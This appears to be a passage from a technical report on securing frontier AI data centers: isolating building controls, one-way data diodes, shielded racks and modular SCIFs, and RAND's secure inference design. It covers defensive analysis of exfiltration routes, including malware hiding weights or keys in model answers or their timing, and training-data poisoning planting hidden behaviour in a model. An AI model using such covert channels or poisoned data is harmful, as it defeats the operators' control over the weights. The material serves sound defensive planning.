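Documented sabotage is much rarer than this exposure would suggest. Uptime Institute recorded no data center outages caused by sabotage in 27 years of incident reports up to 2021. Ascierto and Traver caution that some incidents recorded as human error could have involved unauthorized actions. A state running a top-priority operation would also try to make the sabotage look like an accident, and would probably save it for a crisis.

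Official advice for AI data centers covers this subject only briefly. Guo and Tomlinson leave power and cooling controls out of their draft, noting only that attacks on them can stop a data center. NIST separately warns that connecting building systems to corporate networks and the cloud raises the risk of attack, and it plans to publish a draft revision of its general guide to operational technology later in 2026. Britain's NPSA is more specific, suggesting that owners ask whether the building system connects to customers' networks, whether staff run it from a secure area, and whether anyone has tested it for weaknesses and fixed what they found.

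The controllers inside the secure hall should have no connection to the building's control system. Some equipment makes this difficult. A cooling cabinet, for example, may connect to both the building controls and the network that manages the servers, and so can become a bridge between them. The owner has to disconnect one side or install separate sensors.

The cooling plant outside needs little information from the hall. If the plant keeps the chilled water at a fixed temperature and pressure, valves inside the hall can adjust the flow to what the racks need, and no commands have to pass between the hall and the plant.

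### Letting readings out and keeping commands out

The plant's operators may still want temperatures and fault reports from the hall, which a data diode can provide. In the simplest design, a light source on the inside sends signals through one optical fiber to a detector on the outside. The outside unit has no light source and the inside unit has no detector, so nobody can send a command back through the fiber, whatever software they control.

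Most control equipment is designed for two-way communication, in which a central computer requests a reading and the device responds. A small computer inside the hall therefore has to collect the readings and send them through the diode, and another outside has to make them available to the building's system. The outside computer can't request a lost message again, so the inside one sends every message more than once.

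A diode that faces outward stops sabotage, but stolen data can leave through it. RAND's inference design points its diode inward, so data can enter but not leave. To limit theft, an outgoing link for sensor readings must be very slow. Two thousand sensors, each sending a two-byte reading every 10 seconds, need only 400 bytes per second. A serial port that carries 960 bytes per second would be enough. A 10-terabyte model would take about 330 years to pass through it, but an encryption key would take a fraction of a second. A cautious laboratory could replace the diode with a few outgoing relay signals, such as "cooling fault".

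In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues mention one-way hardware only as part of NIST's general list of ways to control information flow. They do not specifically require diodes for building controls.

If the control systems accept no incoming commands, suppliers can't diagnose faults remotely, so their engineers have to travel to the site and work under escort. The operator also needs its own trained staff on every shift. If the chillers and generators have no network path to protected information, their controls can stay outside the Red Zone. The people who run them then don't need the highest vetting grade, but they need more vetting than ordinary maintenance contractors usually get because they could shut down the hall.

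### Telecom entry and crosstalk

Telecom cables enter through underground pits and usually end in a meet-me room, where networks connect to each other and to the building's customers. NPSA treats this room as part of a customer's perimeter even though the customer does not control it, and recommends locking and monitoring the pits. The SL5 draft's two encryptors protect the traffic's content, but an attacker in the room could cut the cable or record how much data flows and when.

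The owner can avoid the meet-me room by running fiber from the secure hall directly to the edge of the site along two separate routes. Crews can install the new lines alongside the old ones and switch over to them one at a time. A cut cable is less harmful than a power failure, since a training run can usually continue without its outside connection.

Crosstalk happens when a signal in one wire induces a weaker copy in a nearby wire. It gets stronger the longer the wires run side by side and weaker the farther apart they are. NPSA notes that new security equipment can make crosstalk worse, because cameras and door readers add cables. An upgrade could therefore create a leak if installers lay camera cables in the same tray as server cables. NPSA recommends keeping secure and insecure cables apart and using shielded cable or optical fiber. The NIST draft does not cover crosstalk between cables.

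Crews can usually add a second set of trays to a working hall without an outage. Old cables cause more trouble, because staff may not know which ones are still in use. During the conversion, crews should remove every cable they cannot account for.

### Complete separation or shared plant

Complete separation would give the secure hall its own chillers, generators, transformers, fire system and controls. A fault or an intruder in another hall could then do little harm to it. Customers' contractors would also have no reason to enter its plant rooms.

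Separating a secure hall's building systems from those of its neighbors has drawbacks beyond the price of the extra equipment. Ascierto and Traver warn that separate mechanical, electrical and control systems can be prohibitively expensive in buildings that a data center shares with other uses, because the existing systems are so intertwined. A dedicated building with four similar halls is easier to split. IAPS also lists cooling and power systems among the things an attacker could modify before installation, and a new transformer ordered for a known secure hall is a more attractive target than one that has been in a basement for ten years. Separation also gives little protection against a physical attack if the new chillers stand on the same roof as the old ones.

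Whether a laboratory should share chillers and generators depends on the threat that concerns it most. If that is theft, it can share them, because the heat exchanger, filters and isolated controls close most of the routes by which information could leak. Whatever the main threat, the electrical wiring near the racks, the inner cooling loop, the fire panel and the controls should be separate, because they are fairly cheap to duplicate and an attacker gains most from them.

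| Utility | Separate in every case | Separate as well if sabotage is a main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Transformer, filters, batteries | Generators, fuel and their controller |
| Cooling | Inner loop, pumps, air coolers, reserve tank | Chillers and outdoor heat rejection |
| Fire protection | Detectors, panel, gas cylinders | Water tank and fire pump |
| Building controls | All controllers inside the hall | Controls for the dedicated plant |
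| Telecom | Direct fiber and encryptors | Two routes that leave the site at different points |

A laboratory would usually lose hours or days of computing in an attack on the shared plant, but it can never undo a theft of the weights. That favors sharing the large machines and spending the savings elsewhere. But Thiergart and colleagues include availability among the goals of SL5, and a laboratory racing a foreign rival might consider a month without its main cluster a serious loss. Such a laboratory would need its own generators and chillers, with guards around them. Whether or not it shares the plant, the grid connection remains outside its control.

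### Converting one hall while the others run

The owner can do much of the work outside the hall before working on the racks. The table gives a plausible order for the example building. The interruptions it lists are estimates, because no operator seems to have published a record of such a conversion.

| Stage | The hall being converted | The other three halls |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every cable, pipe and valve; remove remote access | Keeps running | Keep running |
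| Install the new transformer, batteries, pumps, tank and panels nearby | Keeps running | Keep running |
| Connect the new equipment to the shared supplies | Runs for some hours without a backup power path | Some hours with less spare cooling or generator capacity |
| Move the computing out; build and test the shielded room | Off, probably for months | Keep running |
| Test power, cooling and fire protection at full load | Off | Risk of disturbance during generator and chiller tests |
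| Cut the old connections; bring in the racks | Off until the accreditation decision | Short fire-alarm interruption, with patrols |

Connecting the new equipment is the riskiest stage for the neighbors. Many data centers feed each server through two independent power paths, so electricians can switch off one path, connect and test the new equipment, then do the same with the other. The servers keep running if all goes well, but a fault on the remaining path during those hours would take them down. A hall with only one path needs a full shutdown.

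Water pipes rarely have a complete second path. If the mains have valves in the right places, the crew can isolate a section and add the new branch. Otherwise it can use a hot tap, which means attaching a valve to the outside of the full pipe and drilling through the open valve into the pipe. This keeps the neighbors' cooling running, but a mistake could flood the plant room.

In October 2023, a contractor upgrading the cooling at an Equinix data center in Singapore sent a wrong signal that closed the valves on the chilled-water tanks. The halls overheated, and customers of the banks DBS and Citibank could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals. The owner of the example building should put the valves under local manual control during the work and agree beforehand on when to stop and reverse each step.

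Once the shielded room is finished, engineers can test it with load banks, which are large heaters that draw power and give off heat as servers would. While the heaters run, the engineers should cut the grid supply, stop a chiller and trigger the fire panel. It is much better to discover a fault, such as a pump with no battery supply, when the room holds 10 megawatts of heaters than when it holds 100 racks of accelerators.

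The old connections should stay in place until the new ones pass their tests, and then be removed completely. A forgotten control cable would undo much of the work, so people who did not install the new systems should check every opening in the wall against the survey. They should also replace every factory password before the first rack arrives.

If the company can't empty the hall, it can still remove remote access, sort out the cables and install a separate transformer, fire panel and control network. These measures make sabotage considerably harder. But power filters do little to contain the room's signals unless the room is completely shielded.

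## Modular and prefabricated secure enclosures

Converting a hall in an ordinary building would close it for months, mainly because a crew has to build and test a shielded room where the racks stood. A factory can do part of that work while the old servers keep running. Prefabricated enclosures come in three sizes: a shielded cabinet around one rack, a room that arrives as panels, and a complete data hall in one or more containers. At every size, factory building saves time on cutting, welding and wiring but little on site preparation, final testing or accreditation, so a vendor's lead time usually covers only part of the wait.

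### The shielded rack

A shielded rack is a metal cabinet with contact strips around its doors, filters on its power lines and narrow metal passages for air, water and fiber. Factory workers weld the body, fit these parts and test the cabinet empty. On site, technicians position the cabinet, install the servers and connect the pipes and cables. They should then measure the shielding again, because the pipes and cables pass through the metal.

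AI hardware is harder to shield. In Data Center Frontier's *Modernizing Legacy Data Centers for the AI Revolution*, Steven Carlini of the equipment maker Schneider Electric says a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators draws 132 kilowatts and weighs up to 5,000 pounds (about 2,270 kilograms). The new servers do not fit older racks, and many arrive with their piping already in place, so the shield has to enclose the whole rack unless the server maker designs it in. Two millimeters of steel on all sides would add at least 160 kilograms, not counting vents and filters.

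The enclosure also has to let heat out. Carlini estimates that 20 to 30 percent of the load in a liquid-cooled data center still needs air cooling, which would be 26 to 40 kilowatts for this rack. If the air warms by 12 degrees Celsius and moves at 5 meters per second, the vents need 0.37 to 0.55 square meters, roughly a quarter to a third of a rack door. A metal honeycomb of that size is possible, but the fans have to work harder to push air through it.

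A cooler inside the cabinet could instead pass all the heat to the water, which would take a flow of about 3.2 liters per second if the water warmed by 10 degrees. The cabinet would then need no air vents. If a pump stopped, however, the rack as a whole would warm by 7 degrees a minute, by a rough calculation, and the chips much faster, so the servers would have to shut down automatically within seconds.

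No maker seems to have published test results for a cabinet that meets NSA 94-106 around a liquid-cooled rack of this power, so a company that wants one should expect to pay for its development and test a prototype at full load. The cabinet may also be useful for only a few years, because it probably won't fit later generations of hardware, whereas a shielded room can outlast several. Carlini notes that Nvidia releases new accelerators every year and that planned racks are approaching 1.5 megawatts, more than ten times the power of the rack he describes.

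Thiergart and colleagues want shielded racks placed inside a shielded Red Zone, so a company that buys the racks still has to build the walls, vestibules and alarms around them. Shielded racks make the most sense for a laboratory that already has a Red Zone and wants to add a few machines that hold weights.

### The room that arrives as panels

For a panel room, engineers measure the hall and locate anything that runs through it. The factory cuts the steel panels and mounts the doors, filters and vents. Workers can assemble the room there, test it and take it apart again. The panels fit through ordinary loading doors, which helps in an old building, and a crew clamps them together on a cleared floor.

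Prefabricating an enclosure saves weeks of metalwork on site and reduces dust and welding near running servers. Emptying the floor, rerouting old pipes and connecting power, water and fire detection take about as long as they would for a room welded in place. A test at the plant proves that the design works, but the crew has to repeat it on site because they remake every seam there.

Factory-made vaults for storage are a more established product. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center accepts those approved by the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, in place of concrete vaults built on site. A company could already keep its backup drives and encryption keys in one. The vault rules cover break-ins, so the company would have to buy radio shielding separately.

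Ordinary data center suppliers now sell prefabricated rooms too. According to Carlini, Schneider Electric builds IT rooms in its factories with racks, cooling and power connections in place, and shipping containers are no longer the default form of modular building. He presents the rooms as a quick way to install dense hardware and does not claim that they resist eavesdropping. A company could set one up inside a shielded shell, dividing the work between AI hardware suppliers and shielding suppliers.

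An attacker could also plant a device at the factory, and a finished wall panel is hard to inspect because its wiring and insulation are sealed inside. For SCIFs at US diplomatic sites abroad, the center separates building materials that inspectors can check from those they can't. Materials they can't check normally have to come from US suppliers and travel either with an approved courier or in tamper-evident packaging. If the courier loses sight of a shipment, the builders may not use it. A domestic buyer who expects the SL5 attacker would benefit from adopting the same rules.

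A buyer can also order a few extra panels and cut some open at random. If an attacker has tampered with the whole batch, opening one panel is enough to find out. But if the attacker has altered only one panel out of 20, opening two finds it just 10 percent of the time. To catch that kind of tampering, the buyer needs its own people at the plant while workers close up the panels.

### Approval of factory-made SCIFs

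The center applies the same standards to a SCIF wherever it is built, and its manual explicitly covers prefabricated structures, containers and modular units. The manual also warns that manufacturers' claims that a product is "built to SCIF standards" and needs no modification may not be accurate. The accrediting official has to approve the design concept, the construction security plan and the final design before construction starts, which for a factory-made unit means before the factory starts work. A company that buys a finished unit from stock is seeking these approvals after construction and may have to pay for changes.

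Approval of one unit does not carry over to an identical one. The official and the site's security manager are supposed to assess the threats and weaknesses of each proposed SCIF, and these can differ greatly between identical containers. One may stand in the middle of a military base and the other beside a road, with different neighbors and a different guard force.

The government uses "reciprocity" to mean that one agency can use a facility that another has accredited. A briefing from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024) lists reciprocity among the 17 parts of the US intelligence community as one purpose of the specifications. A second facility built from the same drawings still needs its own accreditation, though its review should go faster because the official has already seen the design. Nobody seems to have published how much time this saves.

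Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security officer accredits the Red Zone and could approve a design once for all its copies. A reasonable compromise would be to approve the drawings and materials once, then test the shield, doors and alarms of every unit after installation. Thiergart and colleagues list whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance as an open question, and approving untested units would weaken that assurance further.

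The center has a separate category for temporary SCIFs, which can be trucks, trailers, prefabricated buildings or tents. These serve emergencies, military operations and similar needs. Their accreditation lasts at most one year unless the official accepts a reason to extend it. A company could not use this category for a permanent data center, but it might be a useful model for a stopgap.

Vendors sometimes blur the two categories. KL Security's *SCIF Container Series* counts temporary SCIFs among its modular ones, then says that modular SCIFs can be permanent and arrive "wired and ready for use". Adamo Security, another vendor, more accurately says that the maker normally fits out a 20- or 40-foot shipping container, a truck delivers it to the customer, and the official can accredit it only after delivery, under the same specifications as a fixed SCIF.

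Shielding claims need similar care. MOS Equipment's *Mission Darkness Containerized SCIF* advertises "up to 100 dB" from 10 kilohertz to 18 gigahertz. That range extends above the highest frequency in the NSA specification but leaves out 1 kilohertz, where the NSA also sets a value. Because "up to" describes the best reading and a room's rating depends on its worst, a buyer should ask for the full test results at each frequency, with every door and filter included.

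### Containers for classified computing

The best-documented product of this kind is the AWS Modular Data Center, which Amazon's cloud business announced for the US Defense Department in February 2023. AWS offered it under a cloud contract also open to Microsoft, Google and Oracle. ZDNET's *AWS unveils Modular Data Center for Pentagon's $9bn JWCC deal* noted at the time that AWS had shown only a 3D rendering.

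Each AWS unit joins two 20-foot containers into one shielded enclosure for up to five racks, with its own cooling, fire suppression and backup power. AWS says that it designed the unit to meet ICD 705 and that customers can have it accredited for the most closely held intelligence. A private AI laboratory can't simply order one, because AWS sells it only to US government customers under that contract.

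AWS describes six stages from order to use, but it gives durations for very little of the process.

| Stage | Time that AWS states | What the factory saves |
|---|---|---|
| Order and consultation | First contact within two business days | Nothing |
| Site inspection and preparation | None | Some work, since the site needs only a pad, power and fiber |
| Purchase order, then building the unit | None | Most of the construction on site |
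| Delivery | None | Nothing; the unit has to travel by road, rail, ship or military aircraft |
| Assembly and testing | Usually one to two weeks | Several weeks or months of building work |
| Accreditation, then installation of classified racks | None | Perhaps some review time |

Modular building usually saves time because the factory and the site crew can work at the same time. AWS loses part of this advantage because it starts building only after its technicians have inspected the site and the customer has placed the order. The one to two weeks AWS gives for installation also don't include the racks for classified work, which AWS installs only after the customer has found the right official and had the unit accredited. No customer or government agency seems to have published how long any of these steps took, so the installation time is a vendor's claim.

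These units are tiny by AI standards. The power connection is rated at 175 amperes, three-phase, with a second one in reserve. At 480 volts, this supplies at most about 145 kilovolt-amperes for servers and cooling together. AWS lists its Outposts racks, cloud servers installed at customers' own sites, at 9, 13 or 26 kilowatts. Five of the largest would need 130 kilowatts, leaving almost nothing for cooling. The practical computing load is therefore probably under 100 kilowatts, less than that of one of Carlini's Blackwell racks.

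Other containers are about the same size. Schneider Electric's *Standalone 90kW Modular Data Center Specification* describes a module 13.7 meters long that holds 12 to 14 racks, with a limit of 90 kilowatts in total and 12 per rack. It weighs 25 tonnes empty and nearly 45 with equipment. A standard shipping container may weigh only about 30 tonnes loaded, so at least some of the racks would have to travel separately. Microsoft's Modular Data Center runs Azure Stack Hub, a version of the company's cloud for customers' own sites, according to Microsoft's *MDC requirements overview*.

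An SL5 operator would also have to change how the AWS unit runs. Its sensors monitor the cooling and power as well as the fire alarm, door locks and intrusion detection, according to AWS's documentation, so someone who broke into the cooling controls might be able to see the alarms. Customers can connect this monitoring to the AWS cloud, which is convenient at a remote base but couldn't be allowed in a Red Zone. AWS's own technicians maintain the unit, and they would need an escort every time.

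Space inside is also tight. A single Red Zone vestibule 1.5 meters deep would take up a quarter of a 20-foot container's length. One advantage of the small size is that two people working in a container can always see each other.

### Prefabricated sections for large AI halls

The commercial industry has mostly shifted from containers to larger prefabricated units. w.media's *The prefabrication revolution in data centers* describes containers as products for remote places and special uses, while large builders order complete power units and chilled-water plants that a crane sets in place within days. Bisnow's *With Speed At A Premium, Big Tech Data Centers Are Going Modular* quotes David Fanning of the architecture firm Gensler, who says the industry went quickly "from modular emerging to modular prevailing".

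The most ambitious example is Project Houdini, a reported Amazon program to have factories build large hall sections with racks, power distribution, cabling, lighting, and fire and security systems already installed. Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026) relays a Business Insider report, based on internal documents, that this would cut server installation from about 15 weeks to two or three and save up to 50,000 hours of electricians' work per data center. Amazon expected to have the system ready by August 2026. Shih (2026), in *Amazon's Project Houdini reported to be underway*, noted on April 20 that Amazon had not officially confirmed the project. The figures are therefore internal targets, and no public record seems to show a finished hall that met them.

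Houdini's saving of 12 or 13 weeks applies to one stage of construction. Longport's *SemiAnalysis*, a summary of a report by the research firm of that name, states that modular methods shorten the whole project by about 36 percent, or seven to nine months, which implies a conventional schedule of 19 to 25 months. Houdini would account for about three of the months saved, and most of the rest presumably comes from prefabricated power and cooling plants.

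A secure data center could use such plants easily, because they stand outside the shield and don't need to handle protected data. The hall sections are harder to use because they are pieces of an ordinary room. They would need a shielded shell around them, with a door or removable wall panel large enough for them to fit through. The crew also has to test the empty shell before bringing the sections in.

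Many factory workers and subcontractors would also handle the pre-installed cables, locks and alarms. An SL5 builder would do better to order the sections without security equipment and have its own vetted staff install it. That would use some of the weeks saved, but probably not most of them.

### A 100-megawatt cluster in small enclosures

A cluster with 100 megawatts for its computers has 758 racks at 132 kilowatts each. This example assumes that each rack holds 72 accelerators, as Nvidia's Blackwell racks do, and that each accelerator has one fiber link to the network that joins the racks. The company could shield each rack separately, modules of ten racks, ten rooms of 76 racks, or one hall containing them all. With 1.2-meter aisles, the racks need about 1,400 square meters, which is large but not unusual for a single hall.

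The links matter most for training, in which the chips constantly exchange data. If every chip sends equal amounts to all the others, and the cluster is split into *M* equal enclosures, the share of traffic that leaves its enclosure is about

1 − 1/*M*

With two enclosures, half of the traffic passes through their walls, and with ten, 90 percent does. The table assumes that the company keeps the network at full speed, with two doors per rack or module and four per room.

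| Enclosure | Number | Heat leaving each | Shielded doors | Traffic that leaves its enclosure | Accelerator links through the shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rack | 758 | 0.13 MW | About 1,500 | 99.9% | About 55,000 |
| Ten-rack module | 76 | 1.3 MW | About 150 | 98.7% | About 54,000 |
| 76-rack room | 10 | 10 MW | About 40 | 90% | About 49,000 |
| One hall | 1 | 100 MW | A few | None | None |

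Equal traffic is the worst case. Engineers can let the chips in each rack combine their results first and send out only the total. Scaling the earlier estimate of 131 gigabytes per second for 128 GPUs gives about 74 gigabytes per second for a rack of 72, which fits on two 400-gigabit-per-second links. The whole cluster would then need about 1,500 links through the rack walls instead of 55,000. Real training runs would need a number between these two, and a company that builds for the lower one limits which training methods it can use later.

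Fibers between shielded racks in the same Red Zone need no additional encryption, because Thiergart and colleagues already require the accelerators to encrypt everything they send each other, including inside a rack. They acknowledge that commercial chips still fall short of the draft's hardware requirements. However, the shielding installer has to fit a narrow metal passage for every fiber, and inspectors have to check all 55,000 passages.

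Placing modules in a yard is much worse because the ground between them is outside the Red Zone, so every link between modules needs the alarmed conduit that the draft requires for enclave traffic. If the company treats each module as its own Weight Enclave, the draft prohibits direct network connections between them, which would make it impractical to train one large model across them.

The yard would also be large. At 100 kilowatts each, a generous estimate for the AWS unit, a 100-megawatt cluster would need 1,000 units. AWS asks for 8 feet of clear space on every side, so each unit would occupy about 107 square meters and the whole yard about 11 hectares, not counting generators and cooling. Each unit would have its own doors, alarms and fire system, and two people with security clearances would have to go from unit to unit all day.

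Repairs are a burden even with shielded racks in one building. At 18 servers per rack, the cluster has about 13,600 servers. If one server in 2,000 fails every hour, the high rate used earlier for a smaller hall, technicians would make about 160 repairs a day and open roughly 150 different racks, or one in five. Each of those racks would lose its shielding for part of the day, and someone would have to check its contact strips afterwards.

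Denser racks would reduce all these numbers. At one megawatt per rack, the cluster would need only 100 racks, but each rack would have to discharge 24 liters of warm water per second through its shield. It is unknown whether anyone can build a shielded cabinet for such a rack.

### Which work fits in a module

Modular enclosures are best suited to storing model weights. A 10-terabyte model fits on a few drives, which need little power or cooling and no constant connection to anything. A factory-made vault in a guarded building can hold them, and a company could install one years before it has a hall ready for SL5.

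Modular enclosures also suit running finished models, within limits. A single rack can hold a whole model, and separate copies rarely need to exchange data, so a company could start with one secure room of ten racks and add more as demand grows. But all the copies have to share one limit on outgoing data, and the earlier example of 1 megabyte per second would carry the text from only about 100 racks. Beyond that, more modules are useful mainly for work whose output stays inside. Each new site also adds another copy of the weights to protect.

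A modular enclosure can handle a small training job if the whole job stays inside it. Ten racks hold 720 accelerators and draw about 1.3 megawatts, which is enough to adapt an existing model to a new task or run many research experiments, but not to train a new frontier model from scratch. Frontier training belongs in one large shielded hall, with factory-made sections inside it and factory-made power and cooling plants outside.

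Whatever the enclosure's size, the contract should require a shielding test at the final site with all pipes and cables connected, and the buyer should withhold part of the price until the enclosure passes. A maker that builds to the standard has little reason to refuse these terms.

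## Facilities designed for security from the start

Upgraded halls and factory-made modules both start from a general-purpose data center and add controls around whatever could leak. A company building on an empty site can also leave out components that would need such controls. For example, most servers contain a small management processor that lets administrators restart them remotely. In an existing hall, the operator has to isolate that processor's network, change its passwords and watch its traffic. A designer who orders custom servers without the processor avoids the need for these controls.

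Leaving out a service also removes its connections to the others. If *n* services can all exchange data with each other, engineers have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, so reducing 40 services to six reduces the pairs from 780 to 15.

The usual approach against weaker attackers is to add controls. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack. RAND designed the controls for companies to introduce gradually over six to 12 months. The SL5 draft also adds controls, because Thiergart and colleagues want a standard that keeps researchers productive and can be updated. RAND's SL5 design, the secure inference data center (SIDC), gives up much of that flexibility.

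### A safety method applied to theft

Part of the case against relying on added controls comes from *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a presentation at MIT in March 2026 (Comer and Young, 2026). It uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method engineers developed to prevent accidents in complex machines. An analyst lists the losses that must not happen, maps every person or device that gives commands, and then works out which commands could lead to a loss. In a data center, one such loss is a copy of the weights ending up outside the building, and one dangerous command is an order to export a file that nobody outside needs.

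Comer and Young began with a generic data center and the steps needed to run it. They cut unnecessary steps and features, defined what each remaining controller must and must not do, and then repeated the process. This led them to five design choices. The table's last two columns are inferences about what each choice achieves.

| Topic | Comer and Young's choice | What it removes | What users lose |
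|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Delay-tolerant, intermittent service | Emergency repairs and remote support | Answers at any moment |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Updates and logins that an intruder could exploit | Live data and quick fixes |
| Design | Custom, special-purpose | Unneeded functions of standard products | Cheap equipment from stock |
| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Most deliveries that could hide a device | Easy replacement of hardware |
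| People | Few on site | Most potential insiders | Fast maintenance |

They concluded that a general-purpose design with added controls has "limited upside". One reason may be that the controls add risks of their own. Monitoring software, for instance, usually needs high privileges on every machine, so an attacker who takes it over gains those privileges.

One advantage of standard products is that thousands of customers and researchers have already searched them for flaws. A custom part may have flaws that only a state agency ever finds.

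Comer and Young offer no measurements or side-by-side comparison, so their conclusion is an expert judgement. Comer works at RAND, which published a design with very similar restrictions four months later. Their study is therefore better evidence of how RAND reached its design than of whether the design is right.

### One request through RAND's design

The SIDC is a purpose-built SL5 facility that runs trained models. RAND's design combines strict partitioning, one-way data diodes and "cross-realm" protocols, which are rules for passing messages between separately protected parts of the system. Engineers prove mathematically that these protocols work as specified.

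Two classic security models, summarized in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026), help explain why the facility needs more than diodes. Under the Bell-LaPadula model, secrets stay safe even in a compromised system if no information can leave it. Under the Biba model, less trusted systems can't corrupt a trusted system that receives nothing from them. A diode can enforce either rule physically, but a firewall can't, because an attacker who takes over its software can change its settings.

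An inference service has to break both rules, because each prompt comes from a less trusted place and each answer leaves a place that holds secrets. The designer can't forbid these two flows, but can make them very narrow and check everything that passes.

Suppose an analyst at a government agency asks the model a question about a report. The steps below show one way RAND's elements could fit together, though RAND's own layout may differ. As in Anthropic's account of confidential inference, they separate the API server, which turns a prompt into tokens, from the inference server, which runs the model and is the only one of the two that handles the weights.

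1. Before any request arrives, a small loader program decrypts the weights into the accelerators' memory and erases the key.
2. The analyst's terminal encrypts the request, pads it to a fixed size and sends it to an intake computer outside the protected area. The intake computer sends several copies through an inward diode, in case one is lost.
3. A prompt partition checks the analyst's signature and the format of the message, decrypts it and turns the text into tokens. It holds no weights.
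4. The model partition receives those tokens and produces the answer as more tokens. It has no outside connection.
5. An output partition checks that the answer matches one approved request and is not too long. It then pads the answer to a fixed size and encrypts it for that analyst alone.
6. At the next scheduled release, an outward diode passes the answer to a delivery computer, where the analyst collects it.

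The cross-realm protocols would govern the handovers between partitions. Engineers could try to prove, for example, that these protocols never release an answer without a matching request. An intruder who took over the prompt partition could read prompts but not weights, while one in the model partition could read the weights but would have to hide them in answers to get them out.

If the facility has few users, those answers can carry little stolen data. At 17 bits per token, 10,000 answers a day of up to 1,000 tokens each can carry at most about 21 megabytes, so copying a 10-terabyte model would take about 1,300 years. The popular chatbot in the earlier example sends enough text to carry the same model in 35 days. However, a 256-bit key fits in 16 tokens, which is why the loader has to erase the key before the first prompt arrives.

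Malware can also leak data through the timing of answers. If it can choose the millisecond at which each answer leaves, within a window of about one second, it can send 10 bits per answer, or a whole key in 26 answers. Releasing answers on a fixed schedule prevents this, but is practical mainly for services whose customers can tolerate delay.

### From concept to circuit

In RAND's "concept-to-circuit" method, designers start with the facility's purpose and keep only the features it requires, down to the electronics. In RAND's example, the output partition only has to match requests, count tokens, pad and encrypt, so a fixed circuit could do the work without an operating system or any way to load new instructions.

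A small component is also easier to prove correct. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for showing that a design meets its specification for every possible input. Testing can't show this, because even a 64-byte message has 2⁵¹² possible values. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, spent about 20 person-years proving roughly 8,700 lines of code, including the work on their tools. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years. Better tools have probably reduced the work since the proof's publication in 2009, but Nevo notes that leading AI laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines. Proving a whole system correct is therefore realistic only if its designers keep it very small.

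A proof does not help if the specification is wrong, if the chip leaks signals, or if the manufactured chip differs from its design. No one can write a complete specification of what a model with a trillion weights should answer, either. The model and its accelerators would therefore remain unproven, and the facility would rely on the small proven parts around them.

### What users give up

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make the design unsuitable for general use. The model can't search the web or work in a customer's systems. If the facility releases answers only every ten minutes, an AI agent that has to consult outside sources 200 times needs at least 33 hours. Engineers can put some tools and reference data inside, but each addition gives them more to verify.

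Hardware failures also make it harder to keep few people on site. At the high rate used earlier, one server in 2,000 fails every hour, so a rack of 18 servers has a 22 percent chance of running for a week without a failure. At a tenth of that rate, the chance is 86 percent. If a model needs the whole rack, one failure takes that copy offline until someone visits. An operator who wants to limit visits to once a week therefore needs spare racks, or a model small enough to run on part of one.

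Some government users already work under similar restrictions. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped AI systems, which have no outside network connection, because cloud-based models can expose sensitive data. For an agency that reads classified reports on isolated computers, a slow answer from a strong model may be a big improvement, but a software company would probably choose an ordinary cloud service.

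### What training would demand

A facility that only runs a model never has to change the weights, so it can detect any alteration by computing a short digital fingerprint of the files each time it loads them and comparing it with a stored one. During training, the weights change at every step, so there is no correct fingerprint to compare them with. An attacker who tampers with the weights, code or data might plant hidden behavior in the finished model.

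Training also creates many more copies to protect. A cluster that saves a 10-terabyte checkpoint every hour writes 240 terabytes of portable copies a day. Real checkpoints are often larger because they include the training program's own records.

Checking the training data is much harder than bringing it in. Fifteen trillion words take up about 90 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit data diode could deliver in 20 hours. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 500,000 years to read them, so software has to do the checking, and nobody can prove that the software catches every poisoned document. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that Guo and Tomlinson describe collecting good data and tracking its origin as major investments.

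Fixed software is probably the hardest restriction to keep. Researchers change training code constantly, and reinforcement learning often requires the model to run programs and use tools. The facility would need general-purpose computers for this work, along with the controls that the SIDC is designed to avoid. It would also need more people, because a failure can interrupt thousands of accelerators working as one machine. Linking several small facilities doesn't solve the problem. Guo and Tomlinson warn that training across sites relies on public networks, where attackers can intercept traffic, and the SL5 draft keeps each Weight Enclave inside one facility.

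Training suits a sealed building in one way, because a run has almost nothing to send out until it finishes. If the engineers who monitor the run worked inside, the building could have an inward data diode and no outgoing link. A new campus could put this building next to an inference facility and move the finished weights between them under guard. The training building would need far more power, staff and software changes, so a company would learn more quickly by building the inference facility first.

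### Whether anyone could build one today

RAND claims that companies or governments can build SIDCs today with proven technologies. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was not yet possible. The two positions are compatible if the newer claim covers only a small facility with fixed software and few users.

Many of the parts exist. Engineers can build data diodes from commodity hardware, shielding suppliers sell suitable rooms, and seL4 shows that a team can verify a small but useful piece of software. But Comer and Young also call for custom, special-purpose equipment, which is unproven until someone has made it and experts have tried to break it.

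RAND's claim is weakest on accelerators, because commercial chips still fall short of the SL5 draft's hardware requirements. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that current protections for AI computing offer some security but were not designed for sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. It proposes a secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights, do all the computation inside and accept only a few kinds of request. The module would apply the SIDC's approach to a single piece of hardware, but nobody has yet built one for a frontier model.

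RAND's design may be able to tolerate weaker chips by surrounding them with diodes and partitions, as long as nobody can tamper with the chips before delivery or reach them afterwards. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping, so it does not treat the design as ready to build. Its claim is plausible if it means that a team could start now without a scientific breakthrough. Nobody has publicly shown that the complete system can resist a state agency.

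### Nevo's construction program

In 2025 Nevo proposed a more gradual approach as part of a national security sprint of two to three years. The departments of Defense and Energy and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, would first study whether an SL5 data center is feasible. They would assess existing government and commercial facilities for retrofit potential, write construction requirements and determine who has legal authority to build. Nevo thought no existing facility was good enough, but he did not rule out upgrading one.

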